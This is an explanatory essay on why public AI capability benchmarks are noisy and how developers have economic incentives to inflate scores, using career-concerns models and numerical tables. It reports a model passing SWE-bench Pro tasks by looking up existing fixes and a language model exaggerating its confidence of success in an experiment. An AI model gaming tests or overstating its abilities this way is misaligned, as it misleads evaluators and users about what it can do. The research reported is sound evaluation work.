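# How AI developers work to look capable when public evaluations are noisy

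## What public capability evaluations measure, and who acts on them

A capability evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs a type of task, such as answering science questions or repairing software. Companies that train large models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish evaluation scores when they release a new model. Outsiders rely on these scores because they have few other ways to compare models. But the scores are noisy, and a developer can often raise them without improving its model to the same degree, so it has a reason to work on looking capable as well as on improving the model.

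### Who runs the tests

Most public evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problem reports from real software projects, and a model solves a task if its fix passes a set of automated tests. The people who write benchmarks increasingly work in the industry whose models they test. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 2025 and found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors were in industry and 39.0% in academia.

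A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Sometimes the benchmark's maintainers run it, as they do for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Independent organisations also evaluate models, such as Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks itself and collects the results on a public page. Governments have started to do similar work. NIST, the US standards institute, has announced a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

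Preference arenas rate models by people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, which grew out of the academic group LMSYS, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Each model's rating therefore reflects what visitors like, which may not be what is correct.

When developers release a model, they also publish their own tables of results in blog posts and press releases. They run the tests themselves and decide which results to show. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks across 139 releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release, so readers often cannot compare two models. The individual scores can still be accurate. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores match those from independent runs.

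### Who acts on a score

Customers use scores to decide which model to buy or build on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic says benchmark results increasingly influence decisions about which models to deploy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus suggest in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that a reported improvement of 3% might justify adopting a new model.

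Governments choose among products as buyers, much as other customers do, and decide as regulators what may go on the market. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) interpret the EU's AI Act as making the benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity part of that regulatory decision for high-risk systems. Journalists report scores to everyone else.

Public evaluations are less directly linked to the decisions of investors and recruits. A public ranking would help an investor decide whether to fund a developer and at what price, and help an engineer decide which company to join. Branford and Kraft count recognition, downloads, citations and public trust among the rewards for a record score, and some of that probably reaches investors and job candidates. This is an inference from what such people would want to know rather than from records of what they did.

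Developers also use the results of their own tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company uses capability measurements to inform its decisions about deployment and safety. A score that misleads customers may therefore also mislead the developer when it makes these decisions.

### How large the noise is

Score noise is the part of a score that would change if someone repeated the whole exercise with no extra effort. Its several sources differ a good deal in size.

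Start with the questions. A benchmark's authors could have written many other questions of the same kind, so the ones they did write are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used this idea to bring ordinary survey statistics to AI evaluation. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1−p)/n).

A model that scores 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 points, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 66% to 74%. If a newer rival scores 71% and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either score, or about 2.9 points. With two equally good models, the newer one would finish at least a point ahead by chance in more than a third of such comparisons, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that a model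 is better.

Comparing two models is somewhat more precise when both answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, and part of the noise cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which builds on Miller's approach, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models question by question. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference was about as large as that of one model's score. In the example, this would lower the standard error of the difference from 2.9 points to 2, which is still well above the one-point lead.

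The table applies the formula to five benchmarks, for models that score around 70%. The last two columns show how far one model must lead another for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error (points) | Lead needed, independent errors | Lead needed, Wang's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 7.2 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
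| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but sometimes they are related. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for DROP was three times what the formula gives.

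NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. Most customers care about accuracy on the wider set because they buy a model to answer questions that aren't in the benchmark.

The model itself is a second source of chance. It picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The formula above already includes this variation as long as the model answers each question once. Miller calculates that on a benchmark whose questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance and the model's sampling for two thirds. An evaluator can reduce the variance from sampling by having the model answer each question several times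 and averaging the results. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, comparing models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers the smallest detectable lead from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. The study tested twelve combinations of model, harness (the software, tools and settings through which a model takes a test) and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are), running each combination ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the combinations. One model scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not remove the variation,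 because the computers that serve the model introduce small differences and an agent's early steps affect all its later ones. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly found that about 54% of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

Training adds another source of chance variation. Developers start a training run from random numbers (the seed) and feed in the data in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. The evidence on how much they differ is mixed. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three runs of one recipe that scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics benchmark, while repeated tests of a single finished model typically moved its score by only about 0.6 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling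 error on a 1,000-question test. But *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found a spread of just 0.3 points over three training runs, no more than repeated testing produced. The size of the variation evidently depends on the recipe. For the largest models, it is nearly impossible to measure because repeating the training costs too much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in scores near the end of a single run as a cheap substitute.

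Computing resources also affect scores, at least for agents. Anthropic ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allowances, and it scored 6 points higher with the most generous than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly stopped programs from crashing, and score differences were within what chance would explain. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it could not have solved before, for instance by installing large software packages. The effect on SWE-bench was smaller, about 1.5 points for five times the memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on such tests until the setups are known to match. The harness can have a larger effect. Epoch AI reports that changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese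 model.

Ordinary error bars leave out most of the noise in public evaluations. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined tests in which a second AI model grades the answers. On a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Adding questions does not reduce this variance, so the usual error bar on a big benchmark can be narrow and still badly understate the uncertainty. Messing also cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena is enough to change which model ranks first.

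### True capability, inflation and noise

Chance is only one reason why a score can differ from what a customer wants to know. Write y for the published score and split it into three parts:

y = θ + g + ε.

True capability, θ, is how well the model does on the tasks people care about, expressed on the benchmark's scale. Inflation, g, is the amount by which the developer's effort raised the score beyond any gain in true capability. Score noise, ε, is the chance variation just described, and σε is its standard deviation. Outsiders see only the sum of θ, g and ε. A published 74 could be a true 70 with 3 points of inflation and 1 point of good luck, or a true 75 with no inflation and 1 point of bad luck.

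More questions and repeated runs reduce ε but don't change g. A benchmark with a million questions would measure θ + g very precisely, but a customer who wants to know θ still couldn't separate it from g.

Inflation doesn't always involve deceit. A team may train a model on tasks that resemble a test because it thinks the training is useful in general, and it may be partly right. Other causes of inflation are harder to defend, such as publishing only the best of many runs, or contamination, where a benchmark's own questions or answers end up in the training data. A difference of a few points is noise if one company's computers happen to allow more memory than another's, but inflation if the company tried several memory limits and kept the one with the best score.

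Lucky training runs and benchmark mistakes fit the equation less neatly. A lucky run may produce a model that is better at everything. For a customer who buys that model, the luck is part of θ, but for an investor who wants to know how good the developer's next model will be, it is closer to noise. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Mistakes that affect every model alike distort each model's score more than the comparison between models.

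A model can also raise its own score during a test without the developer having planned it. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, examined how models passed tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the audit is unlikely to have been a marketing exercise. This behavior is a problem for whoever designs the test, but it becomes part of the developer's incentive problem once the developer knows about it and publishes the higher score anyway.

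For that problem, the choices that matter are what the developer trains on, which harness it uses, and which results it shows. Developers may not put much effort into g, since the same engineers could be raising θ. Even if they do, outsiders may not be deceived, because a customer who expects some inflation can mark every score down. If the customer cannot tell how much to mark down, the remaining question is which test designs would shrink g and what drawbacks they would have.

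## Why a noisy score rewards effort to look capable

A developer may have reason to inflate its scores even if customers expect inflation and mark every score down for it. Economists have studied the same problem in managers' careers. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, describes a manager whose talent nobody knows and whose future pay depends on what employers conclude from his results. He can improve those results by working harder, but employers can't see how hard he works. They discount his results for the effort they expect, and he still makes that effort. Economists call this a career-concerns model because the manager works to help his later career, with no bonus or contract that rewards the work directly.

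A developer that publishes a score is in much the same position. There seems to be no published career-concerns model of AI developers, so the version below is an adaptation with illustrative numbers. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) comes closest. It applies Holmstrom's idea of reputation to AI agents that compete for jobs, and counts benchmark scores among the things that build an agent's reputation. But in its model the agent makes the choices, and the company that trained it plays no part.

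### The model with a developer in the manager's place

Suppose that before a new model's score comes out, outsiders' belief about its true capability, θ, follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σθ. The developer has no better information and shares this belief. It chooses an amount of inflation, g, which outsiders cannot see, and gives up γg²/2 in engineers' time, computing and real improvements the engineers would otherwise have made. Each further point of inflation takes more than the one before, and a higher γ increases the amount for every point. The published score is y = θ + g + ε, as before.

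Outsiders expect inflation of g*. They subtract it from the score, which leaves θ + ε if they are right, and weigh the result against what they believed before:

reputation = m + b(y − g* − m), where b = σθ²/(σθ² + σε²).

The updating weight, b, lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when outsiders knew little about the model beforehand and the test has little noise, and close to 0 when they already knew a lot or the test is very noisy.

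The developer can work out how outsiders will react. Luck is zero on average, so a developer that inflates by g can expect a reputation of m + b(g − g*). If each point of reputation is worth V, its expected payoff is

V[m + b(g − g*)] − γg²/2.

One more point of inflation brings in bV and costs γg. The developer stops where the gain equals the cost, at g = bV/γ. Outsiders can do the same calculation, so in equilibrium they expect exactly the inflation that the developer chooses:

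g* = bV/γ.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives this formula for a worker, with V and γ both equal to 1.

Suppose outsiders' initial uncertainty σθ is 4 points and V/γ is 5. The developer would then inflate the score by 5 points if outsiders gave the score full weight. The table gives the outcome for four levels of noise. The second column shows roughly how many questions a benchmark with that much noise would have, if the questions are its only source of noise and the model scores around 70%. The last column is the standard deviation of outsiders' belief about θ after they see the score, which is σθσε/√(σθ² + σε²).

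| Score noise σε (points) | Questions | Updating weight b | Inflation g* (points) | Remaining uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 0.94 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 525 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 131 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 33 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

Outsiders learn more from a more precise test, so the developer inflates its score more. When the noise falls from 4 points to 2, outsiders' remaining uncertainty drops from 2.8 points to 1.8, but inflation rises from 2.5 points to 4. Spending on inflation rises even faster, from about 3.1γ to 8γ, because the cost grows with the square of the inflation, g.

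The incentive to inflate therefore exists because outsiders are unsure about θ and can't see g, not because the score is noisy. Noise weakens the incentive by making outsiders react less to the score. With no noise, the developer in the example would inflate by the full 5 points, and outsiders would subtract 5 and know θ exactly.

Liang gives readers two exercises in which an employer has a second source of information, which raises inflation in one and lowers it in the other. Inflation falls if the published score again has noise of 2 points, but customers also try the model on their own tasks. This gives them a second estimate of θ, with independent noise of 2 points, that the developer can't influence. They rely less on the published score, so the updating weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and inflation from 4 points to 2.2. Their remaining uncertainty also falls, from 1.8 points to 1.3.

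Now suppose that customers don't try the model themselves but learn something about the luck in its score, such as whether the test computers had more memory than usual. If their estimate of this luck, ε, is off by about 2 points, they can correct the score for part of the luck and rely on it more. The updating weight rises to 0.89 and inflation to 4.4 points. The remaining uncertainty is again 1.3 points, so customers are as well informed as when they try the model, but the developer inflates twice as much because the extra information makes the score more reliable.

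Rivals' scores can also strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to inflate its own. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026), which studies workers with related talents, cites earlier work by Meyer and Vickers showing that comparing workers weakens each one's incentive to make an effort if they mainly share talent, and strengthens it if the same noise mainly affects their results. Both apply to AI developers. They draw on the same published research, so outsiders can learn something about one developer from another's score and rely less on the first developer's own. Their models also take the same flawed tests, so comparing scores removes some of the shared error, which makes each score more informative and inflating it more rewarding.

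Yildirim notes that employers get the most effort from a single worker when the market sees the worker's full results. Employers want that effort, but an AI developer's customers have no use for inflated scores, so for them the extra effort is a drawback of publishing everything.

### Why the developer inflates although nobody believes the inflated score

Suppose outsiders' initial estimate is 70, the model's true capability is 72, the noise is 2 points and luck happens to be zero. The developer inflates by 4 points and scores 76. Outsiders expected 74, so they raise its reputation by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, to 71.6. Their new estimate is slightly below 72 because they allow for the chance that the good result was luck. Over many models, their estimates are right on average.

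If the developer doesn't inflate, its model scores 72, 2 points below what outsiders expected. They can't see that the developer held back, so they conclude that the model is probably weaker than they thought and lower its reputation to 68.4. The developer loses 3.2 points of reputation, worth 16γ when V = 5γ, and saves only 8γ in effort.

The developer would do better if everyone expected no inflation and it didn't inflate. Its reputation would still be 71.6, and it would save the 8γ. But if outsiders expected no inflation, the developer could raise its reputation to 74.8 by inflating by 4 points. Outsiders know this would tempt it, so they don't believe a promise not to inflate.

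Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, found the same problem in company accounts. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings later, for instance by spending less on looking after clients. Stein shows that managers who care about the share price have a reason to do this even when investors see through it. Each manager has to take investors' expectations as given, and whatever investors expect, higher earnings today mean a higher share price today. Stein calls the managers "trapped" and compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. The economist Michael Jensen had argued that such managers have no reason to inflate earnings, because doing so is unlikely to fool investors for long.

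The problem in Stein's model depends on what outsiders can see. Investors notice if a company cancels a new factory, so managers cut spending that doesn't show up separately in the accounts. Similarly, customers can see what an AI developer charges and which features it offers, but not how many engineers are working on benchmarks instead of improving the model. Stein also expected this behaviour to be hard to test for with ordinary accounting data, because the investments managers cut most are the ones the accounts don't show separately.

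The effort of Holmstrom's manager produces something for his employer, whereas a developer's inflation, by definition, adds nothing to true capability. The manager's concern for his career can therefore be useful, and under some conditions he works exactly as hard as he should. Holmstrom mentions a closer parallel to inflation, a theory of schooling in which students work hard for good grades although the work makes them no more productive, so all of that effort is wasted. A developer's work on a benchmark is often only partly wasted, because some of it may also raise true capability.

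*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French language models, contains a simpler model of developers' incentives. Each developer chooses how much to contaminate its training data with benchmark data. It gains in proportion to how far its contamination exceeds the average of the others, and contamination also has a downside and a risk of detection. If all developers contaminate equally, none gains and all still bear the downsides, much as in Stein's model. But nobody in this game draws conclusions about capability from the scores, so the model can't explain why a more precise test would lead to more inflation.

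### Why the effort fades and new models revive it

Suppose outsiders test the same model several times, with fresh questions each time, and the developer cares only about its reputation after the latest test. The first score reduces their uncertainty from 4 points to 1.8, so they react less to the second. Over four tests with noise of 2 points, the updating weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44, 0.31 and 0.24, and inflation falls from 4 points to 2.2, 1.5 and 1.2. Holmstrom shows that in general a manager's effort declines towards zero as the market learns his talent, because one more good result then hardly changes anyone's opinion of him.

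The proof that effort fades to zero also requires even a little effort to have a cost. Heinsalu (2018) adds this condition in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, along with some corrections to Holmstrom's formulas. The cost γg²/2 meets the condition. But developers may have some ways to raise a score at no cost, such as reporting the better of two results they already have, and they would keep doing this however little outsiders reacted.

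AI developers rarely stay with one model for long. Holmstrom also considers a manager whose talent changes over time in ways nobody can fully predict, and a sequence of new models fits this case well. Suppose the step in capability from one model to the next is uncertain by 3 points. Outsiders add the average step to their estimate, so its size doesn't affect inflation. Before the second model's score comes out, the 1.8 points of uncertainty left over from the first model combine with the new 3 points to give an uncertainty of about 3.5. The updating weight is then 0.75 and inflation is 3.8 points. Both stay at about that level for every later release, so new models keep inflation close to its initial 4 points.

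A developer may also plan beyond its current release. Outsiders carry over part of a reputation gain to the next model, so inflation benefits the developer more than once. If the developer values its reputation at the next release 90% as much as its reputation now, inflation in the example settles at 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 for a developer that considers only the current release.

Noise discourages inflation less when a developer looks ahead. When scores are noisy, outsiders react less to each one, but they are also slower to revise their opinions, so a gain in reputation lasts longer. With noise of 4 points, a developer that considers only the current release inflates by 2.6 points in the long run. A developer that looks ahead inflates by 4.6 points, almost as much as with noise of 2. In the extreme case, Holmstrom finds that a manager who values the future as much as the present works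 equally hard whatever the noise. Making a test noisier therefore does little to deter a patient developer from inflating its scores, and outsiders learn less from the test.

### What the developer knows about its own model

The analysis so far assumes, as career-concerns models usually do, that the developer knows no more about θ than outsiders do. Yildirim points out that this assumption rules out signalling, in which someone who knows their own ability acts to reveal it. The assumption is doubtful for AI developers because they test their models extensively before release, so they have usually seen far more of a model than any customer has by the time a score comes out.

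In this model, the extra knowledge makes no difference as long as inflating a score is equally hard for strong and weak models. Whether a developer knows its model's true capability is 75 or 65, it gains bV from one more point and gives up γg to get it, so it chooses the same g. Outsiders can then subtract the same amount from each score, and the equilibrium stays the same.

The result changes if the effort needed to raise a score depends on the developer's capability, which the simple formula doesn't account for. Stronger developers may be able to raise their scores with less effort. They would then inflate more, and the gap between strong and weak models would look wider than it is. Outsiders who understood this could still read a high score as a sign of a strong developer. Alternatively, inflation may take less effort for weak models, perhaps because they have more wrong answers left to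 correct. This would narrow the gaps and make the scores harder to tell apart.

Outsiders can also lose a lot of information when the party they are judging knows more than they do. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that knows how likely it is to succeed at a task and tells a user whether its confidence is high or low. The user pays the agent a fee if she gives it the task. She doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or strategic. The paper proves that honest reporting by a strategic agent cannot be an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence without damaging its reputation for honesty.

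Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that, by those odds, it would probably fail. They calculate that this kind of reporting destroys 68% of the gains from using the agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information that even a sophisticated user couldn't recover.

In Holmstrom's model, inflation doesn't mislead outsiders because they know how much to subtract. The user in the confidence game can't do this because an honest report and a bluff look the same. The experiment concerns a language model that reports on itself, so its figures don't apply to companies that publish benchmark scores. But customers would face a similar problem if some developers inflated their scores more than others and nobody outside knew which.

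### What a better score is worth

Inflation in the model is proportional to V, the value of one more point of reputation. The ratio V/γ = 5 is an assumption, and if V were close to zero, developers would have little reason to inflate. The available evidence on V does not directly show how much more a developer earns when its score is one point above expectations.

Zhang and colleagues write, without measuring it, that benchmarks and word of mouth already divide models into leaders and laggards, and that this division strongly affects how much people use them. They also expect customers to judge agents increasingly by how well they do actual jobs. If that happens, customers would give benchmark scores less weight, and b would fall.

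*State of AI* (2026) reports on usage through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Customers evidently consider more than price, so a developer with a good reputation can probably charge more. But many customers may pay for an expensive model because they have tried it and it works, and benchmark scores may have had little influence on their choice. Comparing models also can't show how many customers a developer would lose by raising its own price.

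Investors seem to pay attention to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that in the three days around 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, shares more exposed to AI outperformed less exposed ones by about 1.1% on average. Around 36 releases by other developers, the difference was about 0.3%. But most of these shares are not the developers' own, and a release also brings news about prices and features, so the returns are weak evidence of what a developer gains from a higher score.

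The timing of the market's reaction to DeepSeek R1 suggests that investors don't rely only on a developer's own scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model on 20 January 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after data on the model's adoption and third-party analyses had circulated. Market commentators attributed part of the reaction to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model unusually cheaply. The market reacted immediately, however, when another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out. In the study, the effects were largest for laboratories that competed directly with the new models and lacked other strong assets. Developers may therefore have reason to protect their reputations against rivals' releases as well as to improve them.

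Stein's model suggests that V differs between companies, because managers in the model inflate earnings more when they expect to sell shares soon or when the company has to raise money by issuing new shares. He cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine goals and Japanese executives ranked it last. By the same reasoning, a developer that must raise a large sum next year has more to gain from a good score now than one that funds its research from another business.

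Young companies may be an exception. Stein argues that a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so investors give them little weight and its managers feel less pressure to inflate them. Investors betting on a developer's future models may similarly care less about today's scores. V may also vary for a single developer, because a small gain in score is worth far more if it moves a model into first place.

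If V were large and inflation easy, models should do suspiciously well on the benchmarks that developers care about most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested this by comparing estimates of models' capabilities from 9 benchmarks that developers had optimised for with estimates from 10 that they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report their scores selectively. One explanation is that V/γ is small. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss an effect of a few points. Developers with the same V and γ would also inflate their scores equally, and the test might miss this because the benchmarks they optimise for would just look easier.

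## What outsiders learn when developers inflate unequally

In the basic model, outsiders can work out how much to subtract from a score because they know what reputation is worth to the developer, V, and how costly inflation is, γ. In practice they probably know neither, and both may differ between developers. Outsiders may still know roughly how much developers inflate on average, and subtract that amount from every score. This overrates developers who inflate more than average and underrates those who inflate less.

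### Marking every score down by the same amount

Fischer and Verrecchia analysed this problem in 2000 for managers who report earnings to the stock market. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out their model equation by equation. A manager learns the company's earnings and can change the figure before reporting it, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Investors know how much managers gain on average from a higher share price and how widely this gain varies, but not how much this manager gains. They therefore can't tell whether a good report means that the company did well or that the manager had a lot to gain from a higher share price.

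The model carries over to AI developers if V/γ differs between them. Call this ratio a developer's keenness. If outsiders give the score a weight of b, each developer inflates by b times its keenness. When keenness varies across developers with standard deviation τ, inflation varies with standard deviation bτ, and outsiders have to treat that variation as extra noise. If keenness is unrelated to capability, the updating weight becomes

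b = σθ²/(σθ² + b²τ² + σε²).

The weight b appears on both sides of the equation because a higher b makes inflation more unequal. This makes the score less reliable, which justifies a lower b. Multiplying out gives τ²b³ + (σθ² + σε²)b = σθ². The left side rises steadily from zero as b rises, so only one value of b solves the equation. Outsiders' remaining uncertainty is σθ√(1 − b).

Suppose again that outsiders are initially uncertain by 4 points and the score noise is 2 points. Keenness still averages 5, but we now assume it has a standard deviation of 5. The updating weight then falls from 0.8 to 0.57, and the remaining uncertainty rises from 1.8 points to 2.6.

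Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have a model with a true capability of 72, when outsiders expected 70. A doesn't care about its reputation, so its keenness is 0, while B's is 10. If neither has good or bad luck, A scores 72 and B scores 77.7. Outsiders correct both scores for the average inflation of 2.8 points and estimate A's capability at 69.5 and B's at 72.8, although the models are equally good. They would have estimated 71.1 for a developer of average keenness, so being one standard deviation keener than average raises a developer's reputation by about 1.6 points. A's model would have to be 5.7 points better than B's to get the same score.

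Average inflation is 2.8 points, down from 4 in the basic model, because outsiders react less to the score. But developers save no effort overall, because effort grows with the square of inflation and the keenest developers inflate a lot. If γ is the same for everyone, average effort is about 8.1γ, compared with 8γ when every developer has a keenness of 5.

Some developers now gain from being able to inflate, whereas in the basic model all of them would be better off if nobody could. Nguyen derives the condition for managers. Applied to developers, it implies that a developer gains on average if it is more than twice as keen to look capable as the average developer, or if it would rather look weak (negative keenness). In the example, about one developer in six falls into each group. The other two thirds would be better off if nobody could inflate, so they have some reason to support tests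 that are harder to inflate.

### Why larger tests help so little

The table compares how uncertain outsiders remain when every developer has a keenness of 5 and when keenness varies. The second column shows roughly how many questions a benchmark with that much noise would have. The last column shows how much outsiders overrate a developer with a keenness of 10.

| Score noise σε (points) | Questions | Uncertainty, equal inflation | Uncertainty, unequal inflation | Overrating at keenness 10 |
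|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 525 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 131 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 33 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

If developers inflate unequally, removing all the noise from a 525-question benchmark lowers outsiders' uncertainty only from 2.6 points to 2.5. It also leaves developers like A worse off, because outsiders rely more on the more precise score and so overrate keen developers further.

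Learning about the developers helps more. If customers could explain half of the variance in keenness, perhaps from each company's finances, their uncertainty would fall to 2.4 points. It would fall to 1.5 points if they also tried each model on their own tasks, again with noise of 2 points.

Higher stakes make scores less informative about capability. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ both in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game a measure. As the rewards for a high result rise, results reveal more about people's ability to game the measure and less about their natural behaviour. In the example, differences in capability account for 57% of the variance in developers' scores, and differences in inflation for 29%. If a point of reputation becomes twice as valuable to every developer, the share from capability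 falls to 42%, the share from inflation rises to 47%, and the remaining uncertainty about a developer's capability rises to 3.0 points.

Frankel and Kartik point out that new observers can make a measure less informative for the people who already use it. If investors started to follow a leaderboard that only engineers had read before, developers would gain more from a high score, and the engineers would learn less from the scores.

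What outsiders learn also depends on whether the developers keenest to inflate their scores are the strong ones or the weak ones. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a companion paper, gives an example of each. Students from well-off families tend to be better prepared for college and to get more help studying for the test, whereas sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Among AI developers, a rich company can afford both better models and more work on benchmarks, but a company that has fallen behind may be more desperate for a good result. In the numerical example, the remaining uncertainty is 2.0 points if the correlation between capability and keenness is 0.5, and 3.2 points if it is −0.5. This difference is far larger than any reduction in uncertainty a bigger test could achieve, and it would be hard to find out which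 case applies.

### Customers who take scores at face value

So far, everyone who reads a score has allowed for average inflation. A naive customer doesn't, and so overestimates a model by b times g. If all developers have a keenness of 5 and inflate by 4 points, a customer who gives the score a weight of 0.8 overestimates each model by 3.2 points. Because the error is the same for every model, it doesn't affect a choice between two of them, but it can make a customer think a model is good enough for a job when it isn't. When developers inflate unequally, naive customers can also choose the wrong model.

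Frankel and Kartik explain how a decision-maker can make this mistake. She collects data before anyone has a reason to manipulate it, estimates how well it predicts what she wants to know, and keeps using that estimate after people have started responding to her decisions. A company might do this if it once compared benchmark scores with results on its own work and still relies on that comparison years later.

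Naive customers also make scores less useful for careful ones. Suppose half of all customers are naive, and developers care about the average opinion of their models. The naive half react more strongly to scores, so average inflation rises from 2.8 points to 3.3 and becomes more unequal. Careful customers' uncertainty rises from 2.6 points to 2.8. The naive customers overestimate the average model by 2.6 points, and their typical (root-mean-square) error is 4.1 points. It would have been 4 points if they had ignored the score and kept their initial estimate. Frankel and Kartik likewise find that ignoring the data can be better than using it naively.

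In the confidence game, an AI agent exaggerates its chance of success to a user, who can also do better by ignoring what it tells her. Arghal and colleagues calculate that if all the agents she faces are strategic, she should do the work herself unless more than 64% of them are able.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark also becomes less informative as models improve, even if nobody changes the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the score as

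s = q + ξ + ε/B.

Here q is the model's quality, which corresponds to θ. The term ξ is systematic bias, including contamination and work aimed at the benchmark, so it largely overlaps with g. B is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions separate the leading models. When B falls, the noise term grows.

In the model, a question contributes most to validity when its difficulty is close to the capability of the best models. A question can't separate the leading models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. If they all solve the same 400 questions on a 500-question benchmark, any difference in their scores must come from the other 100. Contamination also lowers a question's contribution. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, so most of the remaining information is in the hard ones. They mention SuperGLUE, a set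 of language tests on which models exceeded human performance within 18 months.

Hard questions have to come from experts who know both their field and where AI models tend to fail. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. These professionals earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data suggest that such experts are scarce. But the data cover training work as well as evaluation, so they are only indirect evidence of what a new benchmark question costs. The company also benefits if its clients believe that experts are hard to find.

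Esposito and Zhang expect private organisations to spend too little on replacing worn-out questions, because regulators, customers and researchers all benefit from a valid benchmark without paying for it. They also expect developers to try to influence which tasks a benchmark includes, and to try harder when more depends on the score.

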